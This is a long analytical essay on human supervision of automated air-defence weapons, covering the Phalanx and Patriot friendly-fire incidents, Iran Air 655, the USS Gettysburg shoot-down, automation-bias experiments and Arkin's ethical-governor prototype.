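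Schuster also thought the gun had fired for 2 to 3 seconds. By his figures, it opened fire 6 or 7 seconds before impact, and if it had fired about 2 seconds later, the missile would have come within 500 metres before breaking up. He estimated that even after a successful interception, about 2 per cent of the debris from such a missile might reach the ship, or up to 70 per cent if the missile were supersonic.

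An operator who began an 8-second check when the missile was a mile and a half away would not have finished before the last safe moment to fire. But the crew may have had much longer. Lendon reports that US warships had stopped dozens of earlier Houthi attacks with missiles that engage at 8 miles or more. At 600 miles an hour, an incoming missile takes 48 seconds to cover 8 miles, which is enough time to identify an object, call an aircraft to ask who it is, or decide to switch the gun to automatic. Lendon does not say whether the Phalanx was in automatic mode, so the interception shows how small the margin was, but not that a machine decided to fire.

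### Why holding fire is not a safe default

In 1987, Iraq attacked the frigate USS Stark with Exocet anti-ship missiles, killing 37 of the crew. A report from GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, uses the Exocets in that attack to illustrate the threat from anti-ship missiles. A gun that held its fire whenever the target's identity was uncertain would sometimes let such a missile through.

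How certain the crew should be depends on what else the object could be. Let *p* be the probability that it is a missile, *M* the number of people who die if a missile gets through, and *F* the number who die if the gun shoots down a friendly aircraft. Assume that the gun always hits. Firing then leads to fewer expected deaths when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*M* + *F*)

If a missile would kill 40 sailors and the only aircraft nearby is a jet with a crew of 2, the gun should fire when the probability that the object is a missile exceeds 2/42, or about 5 per cent. Holding fire at even odds would be a serious mistake. If the object might instead be an airliner with 200 people aboard, the threshold rises to 200/240, or 83 per cent, so the gun should hold fire at even odds, although the radar picture is the same.

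This calculation counts only deaths. Someone who thinks killing an aircraft's crew is worse than failing to save a ship's crew will want a higher threshold, and someone who thinks killing innocent people is absolutely forbidden may reject the comparison. A navy has to settle the matter before it switches the gun on, because the 3 seconds before the last moment to fire are too short to debate it.

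Shooting in self-defence endangers friendly aircraft whatever the weapon. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how an American cruiser destroyed a friendly jet with a missile during heavy fighting. Another of its missiles passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet.

People on the ground are at risk too. At sea, rounds that miss a missile usually fall into empty water, but around a base in a city they come down on streets and houses. In August 2021, attackers fired five rockets at Kabul airport during the American withdrawal. Defense Daily reported that C-RAM shot down one, three landed outside the airfield, and the fifth landed inside it without hurting anyone. Holding fire is harmless if a rocket will land in an empty field, but the ground outside an airfield's fence may be a neighbourhood, and a system that protected only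 the base would leave the people there unprotected.

Crews often have options besides firing and doing nothing. A ship can launch decoys, and C-RAM's alarm can warn people to take shelter even if the gun stays in standby. Such measures matter most when a shot would be impermissible, because they reduce the harm of holding fire, though they do not reliably eliminate it.

### USS Missouri, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, three American warships and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester were shelling an Iraqi-occupied island. Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile from the shore, and Gloucester shot it down. The battleship USS Missouri had meanwhile launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that draws missiles away from a ship. The frigate USS Jarrett, 2 to 3 miles off Missouri's port side, had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode, and the gun fired a short burst at the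 chaff. Missouri's executive officer estimated that four rounds struck the battleship, according to the US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*. Three bounced off, one went through thin metal and a guest cabin, and nobody was hurt.

The department calls this a malfunction and does not explain it. Chaff creates false targets on radar, so the gun may have fired at a convincing false target rather than had a broken part, though the chaff was meant to deceive Iraqi missiles. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* adds that Missouri's own four Phalanxes had also gone from standby to automatic but did not fire, and that the Silkworm was never within range of Jarrett's gun. Jarrett would therefore have lost no protection by holding fire. But its crew could know this only if they knew what the gun was shooting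 at, and a burst of that kind is over in a second or two.

### The Yugiri, 1996

On 4 June 1996 an American A-6E attack aircraft was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer Yugiri during an exercise west of Hawaii. The destroyer's crew were supposed to identify the aircraft first and then fire at the target behind it. Instead their Phalanx, firing 50 rounds a second, hit the aircraft. Both aviators ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri picked them up within minutes.

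The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported the next day that a Japanese navy official at first suspected a mechanical problem and that both countries' ships had stopped firing live ammunition. The newspaper's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that the investigation blamed human error. The gunnery officer gave the order to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain failed to notice the mistake.

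American and Japanese officials disagreed about the length of the tow cable. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives the American figure as about 2.5 miles and the Japanese one as 100 metres. The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake* (1996) reports that the target usually trails as much as 3 miles behind. At the aircraft's speed of 340 knots (175 metres a second), the target would have followed 23 seconds behind it on the longer cable, but little more than half a second behind on the shorter one. Nobody could have safely timed an order to fire within half a second, so any objection to such a short cable would have had to be raised before take-off.

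The accident suggests that a human order is not enough to make these guns safe. A person wrongly gave the order to fire when no missile was coming, the sky was clear, and the crew could have held fire all afternoon. Later versions of the Phalanx have cameras aligned with the barrel that show the crew what the gun is pointing at, which can help with this kind of mistake if somebody has time to look.

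### Decisions made before the engagement

If people cannot reliably stop the gun once a missile is close, they have to set its limits earlier. The most important decision is when to switch from standby to automatic. A ship that can expect 48 seconds of warning can leave its gun in standby until a threat appears. If its radar may not detect a fast missile until the missile is 6 kilometres away, the gun must already be in automatic, perhaps for hours. Every friendly helicopter that flies past during that time is at some risk.

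A crew can also stop the gun from firing in certain directions. Missouri was about 270 metres long, so from 2 miles away it took up at most 5 degrees of Jarrett's horizon. Closing a sector of those 5 degrees and another 5 on each side would have protected Missouri and left 345 degrees open. But the closed sector has to move as the ships do, and Jarrett's Phalanx would not have fired at a missile coming from Missouri's direction. Whoever closes the sector accepts that risk in advance, when there is still time to put another ship on that side.

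Air traffic rules can keep friendly aircraft away from the gun. Suppose a controller needs one minute to notice a stray aircraft and turn it back. At 175 metres a second, the aircraft covers 10.5 kilometres in that time, so if the gun has a range of 3.6 kilometres, the closed zone must extend about 14 kilometres from the ship. This is often practical at sea but impossible at a base beside a runway, because aircraft have to land there. The base's crew can put the gun in standby for each landing and rely on alarms and shelters in the meantime, or they can block the gun from firing along the approach path and accept a gap in the defences.

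Engineers can reduce the danger from rounds that miss by making them self-destruct. The land-based gun fires explosive rounds that do this, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*, whereas the Navy lists armour-piercing rounds for its ships. A 2-second burst fires 150 rounds. If 2 per cent of them failed to explode (an invented figure), 3 would come down intact, along with fragments of the others and of whatever the gun hit. Self-destruction also does not protect an aircraft that the gun has mistaken for its target.

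These measures are a stop-before-choice design in which people do most of the stopping hours beforehand. They make a forced choice less likely but don't rule it out, since an enemy can still attack when a ferry is in the gun's line of fire.

### Does speed justify leaving the decision to the gun?

Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that systems such as the Phalanx protect people from attacks too fast or complex for humans to react to. They add that these systems generally defend against other machines, away from civilians and under human supervision. The US directive on autonomous weapons exempts such defences from its additional senior review, which reflects a similar judgement.

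The argument for automatic fire is convincing for a supersonic missile. Waiting for a person to approve the shot would make it too late, so requiring approval amounts to deciding not to defend the ship. The argument is much weaker for a single slow missile that the crew have tracked for 48 seconds. A navy could require approval in such cases and reserve the automatic mode for the rest, but the procedure would be more complicated and tired people might get it wrong.

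The claim that the guns fire only at objects also needs qualifying, because the Navy's fact sheet lists high-speed aircraft, which have crews, among the targets that the Phalanx engages automatically. Since 1999 a newer version has also been able to engage helicopters and small boats. These are slower than missiles, so a person has more time to decide, and they are more likely to be carrying someone uninvolved in the fighting.

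Critics worry that the argument for defensive weapons will be used to justify offensive ones. The ICRC says armed forces are investing in more mobile and offensive autonomous weapons, and warns that this may erode the limits that now make the defensive ones tolerable. Anderson and his co-authors themselves extend the case for speed to attack, arguing that a shorter gap between identifying a target and striking it leaves less time for civilians to wander into the area. They cite Libya in 2011, where NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow and unable to stay overhead long enough to hit moving vehicles accurately among civilians. They also concede that the line between a highly automated weapon and an autonomous one is "very thin and, in practice, unstable".

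Their point about the shorter gap is sound, but it supports making a weapon fast, not necessarily leaving it unsupervised. The drones that NATO asked for in Libya could wait. An attacker can also usually let a vehicle get away while a person takes 8 seconds to check it, but a captain defending a ship often cannot wait that long.

The hardest case falls between attack and defence. Suppose a drone finds a missile launcher on the coast that will fire at a ship within a minute. Destroying the launcher is an attack, but its purpose is defensive and time is short. If the drone holds off, though, the ship still has its own defences, and the launcher may be parked beside a house. A minute is also long enough for a person to look at the drone's picture, if the link works.

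## The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003: whether a human supervisor can stop a weapon in seconds

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army crew in Kuwait was supervising a Patriot, a ground-based system of radars, computers and missile launchers. The crew had about a minute to decide whether an object on their radar was an enemy missile. They treated it as one, and their interceptor destroyed a British Tornado jet with two men aboard. Ten days later, American soldiers supervising a Patriot killed a US Navy pilot.

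### How the Patriot works

Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In both, the radar detects an object and software classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised weapon. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

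Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft to mistake for missiles. Early studies, in which Hawley took part, found that the Patriot's software could not reliably handle ambiguous cases. When the Army introduced the system in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. It reversed that policy in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for people to control each step, and failing to intercept one can be disastrous. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, recounts how an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran that year, after a timing error in the Patriot's software had degraded its tracking.

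In 2003 the Patriot did well against its intended targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

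Those proportions make even accurate software's missile warnings unreliable. Suppose the software mistook one sortie in 5,000 (an invented figure) for a missile. It would classify 99.98 per cent of the aircraft correctly, yet it would raise eight false alarms alongside the alarms for the nine real missiles. When the crew saw a missile on the screen, the chance that it was real would be only slightly better than even.

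### The British Tornado, 23 March 2003

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2.48 in the morning. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, reports that the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically, but received no reply. The interceptor hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both crew members instantly.

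The summary says that the crew launched the missile but does not specify which mode the battery was in. Hawley's account implies that it was in automatic mode, so the crew may have contributed mainly by not stopping the launch. In either case, the crew followed their rules of engagement, which allowed self-defense against anti-radiation missiles.

The board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, they would probably have seen the track reclassified, because the Tornado's flight path was changing. If they had about a minute, they could have watched for 30 seconds and still had 30 seconds to fire. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives a longer interval of three minutes from the classification to the Tornado's destruction, though this includes the interceptor's flight. The crew might also have switched off their radar, which can make an anti-radiation missile lose its target, but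 that would have left the troops they were protecting without cover.

Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the crew had little reason to doubt that it was. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The software defined anti-radiation missiles broadly enough to cover models from all over the world, and the Tornado fitted that definition when it began its descent. The board thought the definition should have covered only the threat from Iraq.

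Several safeguards had already failed. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and no cockpit warning alerted the airmen. The battery could send encrypted queries but lacked the codes for a simpler kind that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had to reach its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The published route back to the base also did not account for the Patriots' positions.

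The American investigation put more weight on the aircraft. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it concluded that the failed IFF equipment led to the misidentification. The British board agreed that a reply would have prevented the engagement, but five of the eight contributory factors it listed concerned the Patriot and how the Army used it. The British account is more useful to a designer, because some aircraft equipment will always fail, and a weapon that treats a missing reply as evidence of hostility will then endanger its own side.

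Holding fire would have harmed nobody, so the crew had a permissible option, but they did not know it.

### The US Navy F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Units therefore left the software in automatic mode but put their launchers in standby, where they could not fire. This was a sensible precaution because somebody had to act before the weapon could shoot.

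On 2 April, a Patriot unit reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's own seeker detected no missile but picked up Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed him.

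The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different account, based on a summary from US Central Command, in which one battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later another battery did too, and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches. The accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire: in Hawley's, the director accidentally removed a working stop, while in Central Command's, people decided to fire on bad information.

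Neither account says how long the crews had to decide. As a rough estimate, a missile travelling at an assumed 1,500 metres a second covers 60 kilometres in 40 seconds. The director could have used some of that time to compare the track with other sensors while the launchers stayed in standby, or ordered the batteries into semi-automatic mode before bringing them to ready. Once the interceptor was in the air, the only remaining option was to abort it. An Army board thought there had been enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley calls the board's judgment hindsight, and Central Command eventually announced that nobody would face discipline.

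Agreement between the batteries should not have reassured anyone, because the same cause could mislead both. Ding explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. In that case, a second battery's report adds almost no evidence that the missile is real. If the batteries' mistakes were unrelated and each erred one time in a hundred, both would be wrong only one time in 10,000.

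The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before approval could. No more ballistic missiles came during the invasion, so the restriction was never tested against them.

Between the two losses, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and fired at it. He destroyed the battery, according to Ding, but nobody was hurt.

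### Why the crews trusted the software

The Defense Science Board identified three shortcomings. The encrypted IFF worked very poorly, as exercises had already shown. Air-defence units did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, the Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. That arrangement suits a heavy missile attack, when crews might have no time to question each target, but it did not suit a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board wanted more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

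Hawley traces the crews' trust in the Patriot to the Army's pride in it after 1991. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience, and taught them fixed drills that gave little practice in judging unusual cases. A crew that has never seen the software make an error has little reason to look for one. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automatic.

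He also doubts that better training would be enough, because people are bad at watching a machine that almost never needs them. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator directly controlling an engagement already knows what is in the sky, but a supervisor may have to work it out after the alarm sounds, which uses up time the designers had counted on for the decision. Supervisors also lose skills they seldom practise, and they need those skills most in the situations that are hardest to simulate.

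Hawley was defending a long-held position, but he had taken it before the accidents, in a 1992 paper on the dangers of automated air defence. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The British board separately reached a similar conclusion about training. Neither the paper nor the board's conclusion shows that distrusting the system would have been better overall, since trust in it also helped crews engage nine real missiles. Hawley himself accepts that people who intervene too readily could lose a battle against a large salvo.

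### Iran Air 655, 1988

Having a person make the decision to fire does not always prevent mistaken shoot-downs. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was in the Strait of Hormuz investigating reports of Iranian speedboats attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook an airliner, Iran Air flight 655, for an F-14 fighter and decided to fire two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

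The ship's combat system, Aegis, had given the crew the correct altitude. The airliner was climbing after takeoff, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. They had about four minutes between its appearance on radar and the decision to fire, much longer than the Patriot crew had for the Tornado.

The official investigation mainly blamed human error under stress. One explanation was "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack misread evidence to fit it. Ding puts more blame on the design of Aegis, which did not display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare altitudes from different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the project who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued for such an indicator and lost. The crew may also have misread the shrinking distance to the aircraft as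 a drop in its altitude.

In another reconstruction, Aegis may have changed the number it used to label the airliner and reassigned the old number to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received correct data about the American aircraft instead of the airliner. If so, an alert about the change might have been more useful than another person checking the decision.

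Forty sailors were at risk, and possibly 290 people on an airliner, so under the expected-deaths rule from the previous section the crew should have been more than 88 per cent sure of an attack before firing. Misreading the altitude could make a crew that sure of an attack when there was none.

The Vincennes case undermines the assumption that leaving the decision to a human is safer, but it does not show that automatic fire would have been safer. Aegis measured the altitude correctly, but that is much easier than deciding whether an aircraft is hostile. The wider debate about banning autonomous weapons includes the question of whether human error justifies delegating such decisions to machines.

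People who have made such mistakes may still want a human to make the decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that pointed out contradictions might have helped, but he would still leave the decision to a person in close combat on the ground. He is more willing to accept autonomous weapons at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. The Patriot losses are a reason for caution about high altitude, because the sky was crowded with friendly aircraft, which flew 41,000 sorties.

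### Experiments on machine advice

Accidents cannot show how often people correct a machine, because investigators look mostly at cases in which people failed to. Experiments can measure this more directly. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments in which participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulated task and decide whether to kill. Participants made a judgement, heard a robot's opinion and could then change their decision. The robot disagreed at random, so its disagreement contained no information about the target. Participants still reversed their judgement in most cases where it disagreed, and became substantially less accurate. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or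 on a screen. In the second experiment, participants trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make operators more trusting without making them better at noticing errors.

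These results make the behaviour of the Patriot crews less surprising, but they don't show how often a trained crew would miss an error. The participants were members of the public, with no drills, no commander and no missile coming towards them. Experience might teach a soldier when the software fails, or months of correct classifications might make him trust it more. Holbrook's participants formed an opinion before they heard the robot's, whereas a Patriot crew sees the software's label first and may never form an independent opinion.

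These comparisons between advisers and between groups of people also don't measure how performance changes when people have 10 seconds instead of a minute. To find out, an armed force would have to put its own crews in simulators, add false tracks at unpredictable moments and vary the warning time. It would also have to include simulated attacks, because otherwise a crew could score perfectly by never firing.

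### USS Gettysburg and the shoot-downs of 2026

USS Gettysburg, the American cruiser that shot down a friendly F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, had some of the same problems as the Patriot battery in Kuwait. Its crew mistook the jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile. According to The War Zone, the Navy found that the ship's IFF was faulty and that the watch team did not know it. The datalink that shared aircraft positions had also been failing. The ship had reduced its radar coverage for a helicopter landing until shortly before the engagements, and a radar aircraft overhead was having equipment trouble.

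People aboard the Gettysburg decided to fire. The investigators judged the captain's decision wrong given the information he had, though they accepted that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group and had missed the planning for that day's strikes.

Others called for a cease-fire, but the crew ignored or did not hear them. The Navy had a code word for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), commanders saw what was happening too late to use it. The first jet's crew ejected and survived. The second jet was nearly hit about a minute later, so even the destruction of a friendly aircraft did not stop the shooting in time.

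There were more cases in 2026. In March, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during fighting with Iran, and all six crew members ejected safely. Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences in a statement quoted in Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. The Wall Street Journal later reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired the missiles after a misidentification, according to Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*. An American F-16 was lost near Iran on 4 December, and *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that another American fighter is believed to have shot it down. These early reports do not establish what the pilots saw or how much their equipment contributed. If the reports are right about who fired, a pilot in the cockpit did not prevent either mistake.

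### When a veto works

A veto is useful only if the supervisor can tell a wrong shot from a right one in time to stop it. Suppose a battery's software labels eighteen objects as missiles, but nine of them are friendly aircraft. A supervisor who sees only the labels cannot tell them apart. If he vetoes a third of the shots at random, he saves three aircraft on average and lets three missiles through. A supervisor who can ask an air traffic controller where the friendly aircraft are might veto eight of the nine mistaken shots and none of the others.

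Consulting that second source takes time. If the controller needs 20 seconds to answer and the operator needs 5 more to understand the answer and act, the check fits into the minute before the Tornado engagement. If the crew have only 15 seconds, they cannot make an informed veto, and the armed force has to prevent mistakes earlier. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) treats supervision as one of three kinds of human control. Another is to limit what the weapon may do, such as its targets and hours of operation. For the Patriot, this could have meant a narrower definition of an anti-radiation missile. The third is to control the surroundings in which the weapon is used, for example by setting up a safe corridor for returning aircraft.

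The supervisor also needs to know what will happen if he does nothing or changes a setting. Hesitating in effect allows the shot in automatic mode but prevents it in semi-automatic mode. Semi-automatic mode is therefore safer for friendly aircraft but more dangerous if the target really is a missile. Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shoot-down suggests requiring a separate command to fire after the launchers become ready, at least when there is time to give one. When there isn't, the display should warn that bringing the launchers to ready will launch an interceptor.

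Finally, a supervisor has to be free to overrule the software. Someone whose training rewards quick agreement with it will rarely use a veto, even if the veto works well. The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and teaches crews to question the Patriot's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that courses were not substantially longer and that soldiers still moved on before they became fully proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

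## Arkin's ethical governor: a prototype that withholds fire unless an attack is allowed

The US Army relied on Patriot crews to catch the software's mistakes. In 2009 Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built a prototype that uses a second piece of software for this instead. Their "ethical governor" sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that carries it out, and blocks the attack unless it passes several tests. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine running within safe limits.

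According to Communications of the ACM, the US Army funded the work with a three-year, $300,000 grant, and it was unclear when, if ever, the Department of Defense would use the system. Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes the aim as an artificial "conscience" that keeps a robot within the laws of war and its rules of engagement, the orders that specify when a force may fire.

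### How the governor tests an attack

Programmers first write the rules as constraints, which are either prohibitions or obligations. A prohibition specifies when the robot must not attack. One in the prototype protects cultural property and applies when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. An obligation specifies when the robot must attack, for example when it finds an enemy convoy. The governor stores the laws of war in long-term memory, and changing them requires two people's permission. It stores the rules for a particular mission in short-term memory.

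The robot's sensors supply a label for each object, such as "combatant", with a degree of certainty. Somebody has to set the minimum acceptable certainty before the mission. The governor combines the labels with maps and orders to produce statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone", and repeats this each time the robot proposes an attack. It then tests four things in order:

1. The identification of the target is certain enough.
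2. No prohibition applies.
3. At least one obligation to attack applies.
4. Some combination of weapon and release position keeps the expected collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property, within a limit.

In symbols, the governor permits an attack only if

*D* ∧ ¬*F*₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬*F*ₙ ∧ (*O*₁ ∨ … ∨ *O*ₘ) ∧ (*H* ≤ *L*)

Here *D* means that the target is sufficiently identified, each *F* is the condition of a prohibition, each *O* is the condition of an obligation, *H* is the expected collateral damage and *L* is the limit. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".

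The governor must prevent any unethical lethal response from reaching the robot's weapons. It replaces any such proposed response with a null response, so the robot does not fire and carries on with its mission. The governor also sends the planning software the constraint that blocked the attack, so that the software can look for another plan, and alerts the operator to the possible violation.

The third test requires an attack to be obligatory, which the law does not. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, explain that permission alone is inadequate because it leaves open what the robot will attack. If the robot can attack only what its orders oblige it to attack, the operator can read the whole list of targets beforehand and accept responsibility for it.

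### Searching for an acceptable weapon and position

The fourth test begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. The software checks every release position from which that weapon would work, discards those that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least expected damage. If that damage is still over the limit, the software moves on to a less effective weapon. If no weapons remain, the governor blocks the attack.

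The limit depends on the target's military importance, which the prototype grades from 1 to 5. A level 1 target justifies no collateral damage, level 2 low damage, levels 3 and 4 medium damage, and level 5 high damage. The team described these values as purely hypothetical.

Suppose a drone finds three enemy supply trucks beside a road. The trucks are a level 2 target, and the commander has defined "low" damage as no more than 0.5 expected civilian deaths. None of the three options breaks a prohibition. The figures in the table are invented.

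| Weapon and release position | Civilians at risk | Chance that each dies | Expected deaths | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb, from the north | 4 in a farmhouse | 60% | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Missile, from the east | 2 in a parked car | 40% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cannon, from the south | 3 on foot | 20% | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The governor rejects the bomb, then the missile, then the cannon, and outputs the null response. The planning software could then wait for the three pedestrians to walk away, after which the governor would allow the cannon.

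But the cannon failed only narrowly. The governor would have permitted the attack if the camera had missed one of the pedestrians, which would have lowered the estimate to 0.4 deaths, or if somebody had put each pedestrian's chance of dying at 15 per cent instead of 20, which would have lowered it to 0.45.

The order of the search also matters, because the algorithm stops at the first weapon that passes. If the bomb were expected to kill 0.4 civilians and the missile none, the algorithm would still choose the bomb. The duty to choose weapons that minimise civilian harm would require the missile if it were equally effective. A designer could fix this by making the algorithm compare all the weapons before choosing one.

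Setting the limit is harder. Nallur's *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concludes that no known ethical governor could work out whether a response is proportionate. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* argues more broadly that fully autonomous robots could not comply with the rules of distinction, proportionality and military necessity. The prototype avoids the problem by having people grade the target's importance in advance, so the software only has to compare a number with the limit. Schmitt and Thurnher similarly proposed programming a limit on civilian deaths before launch.

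This is a reasonable division of labour as long as the grade stays correct. The trucks become more important if they turn out to be carrying rockets for an attack that evening, and much less important if a ceasefire starts at noon. Someone has to update the grade, or the governor will enforce an outdated judgement. At level 5, where even high damage is acceptable, the limit has no effect unless "high" has an upper bound.

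### The simulated scenarios

The team tested the governor in MissionLab, the laboratory's robot simulator, on a drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. They made the drone propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

In one scenario, the drone found enemy fighters attending a funeral in a cemetery. They were inside the area where it was allowed to attack, but the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. The scenario re-enacts a 2006 incident in which the US military likewise declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

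In another scenario, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. An obligation to engage convoys applied and no prohibition ruled out the target itself, so the governor searched for an acceptable bomb position. It rejected positions that would have damaged the hospital or the apartments, and found one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It permitted the attack because the target's importance justified limited harm.

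A governor must estimate harm to the apartment building's residents separately from damage to the building. In the team's invented statistics, the bomb causes structural damage within 500 feet and can harm non-combatants within 2,000 feet. A building 1,000 feet away would not be structurally damaged, but residents who were outside or near a window would be in danger.

These scenarios did not test whether the drone could recognise a cemetery or a taxi, because they assumed accurate recognition and supplied the necessary information up front (Dennis and Fisher, 2018, *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*). The civilians near the convoy also stayed where they were. A bomb dropped from 5,000 metres takes at least 30 seconds to fall, and a taxi driving at 15 metres a second covers 450 metres in that time. Since the governor works by blocking the release, it would have to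 predict where the taxi might go, as would the munition in the truck example. In both scenarios, holding fire put no one in danger.

### When the governor's information is wrong

Arkin accepts that recognition is unsolved. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he lists it among the "daunting problems remaining", along with turning the laws of war into a form a machine can use. He expects robots eventually to have better sensors than soldiers and to combine information from more sources. He also argues that a robot can take the risk of waiting when recognition is uncertain.

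The governor does withhold fire when the target is uncertain, because the first test then fails. The prohibitions are less safe, because a rule such as the one on cultural property applies only if the governor has information about a nearby landmark. If the map omits the cemetery and the camera fails to detect it, the prohibition does not apply and the attack can go ahead. A rule against hitting trains could have failed in the same way in the smoke at Grdelica.

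Designers could reverse this default so that the governor permits an attack only if the sensors have a clear view of the whole danger area and have found nothing protected in it. That is closer to a fail-safe design, but it would block many lawful attacks in smoke, in bad weather or among buildings.

Even a clear view doesn't help if the software misclassifies what the camera shows. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, notes that people find it increasingly difficult to understand how deep-learning software classifies things. An engineer could therefore read which rules the governor applied and still not know why the camera's software labelled an ambulance as a troop carrier.

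The list of rules may also be incomplete. Nallur argues that designers of rule-based governors must decide in advance which rules to include, so their systems handle unanticipated situations badly. If nobody has written a rule about chemical plants, for example, the governor may treat a tank of chlorine like any other metal tank. Nallur does see an advantage in constraints, because designers can be mathematically certain that the system will never enter a forbidden state. But that certainty holds only if the software's description of the world is correct.

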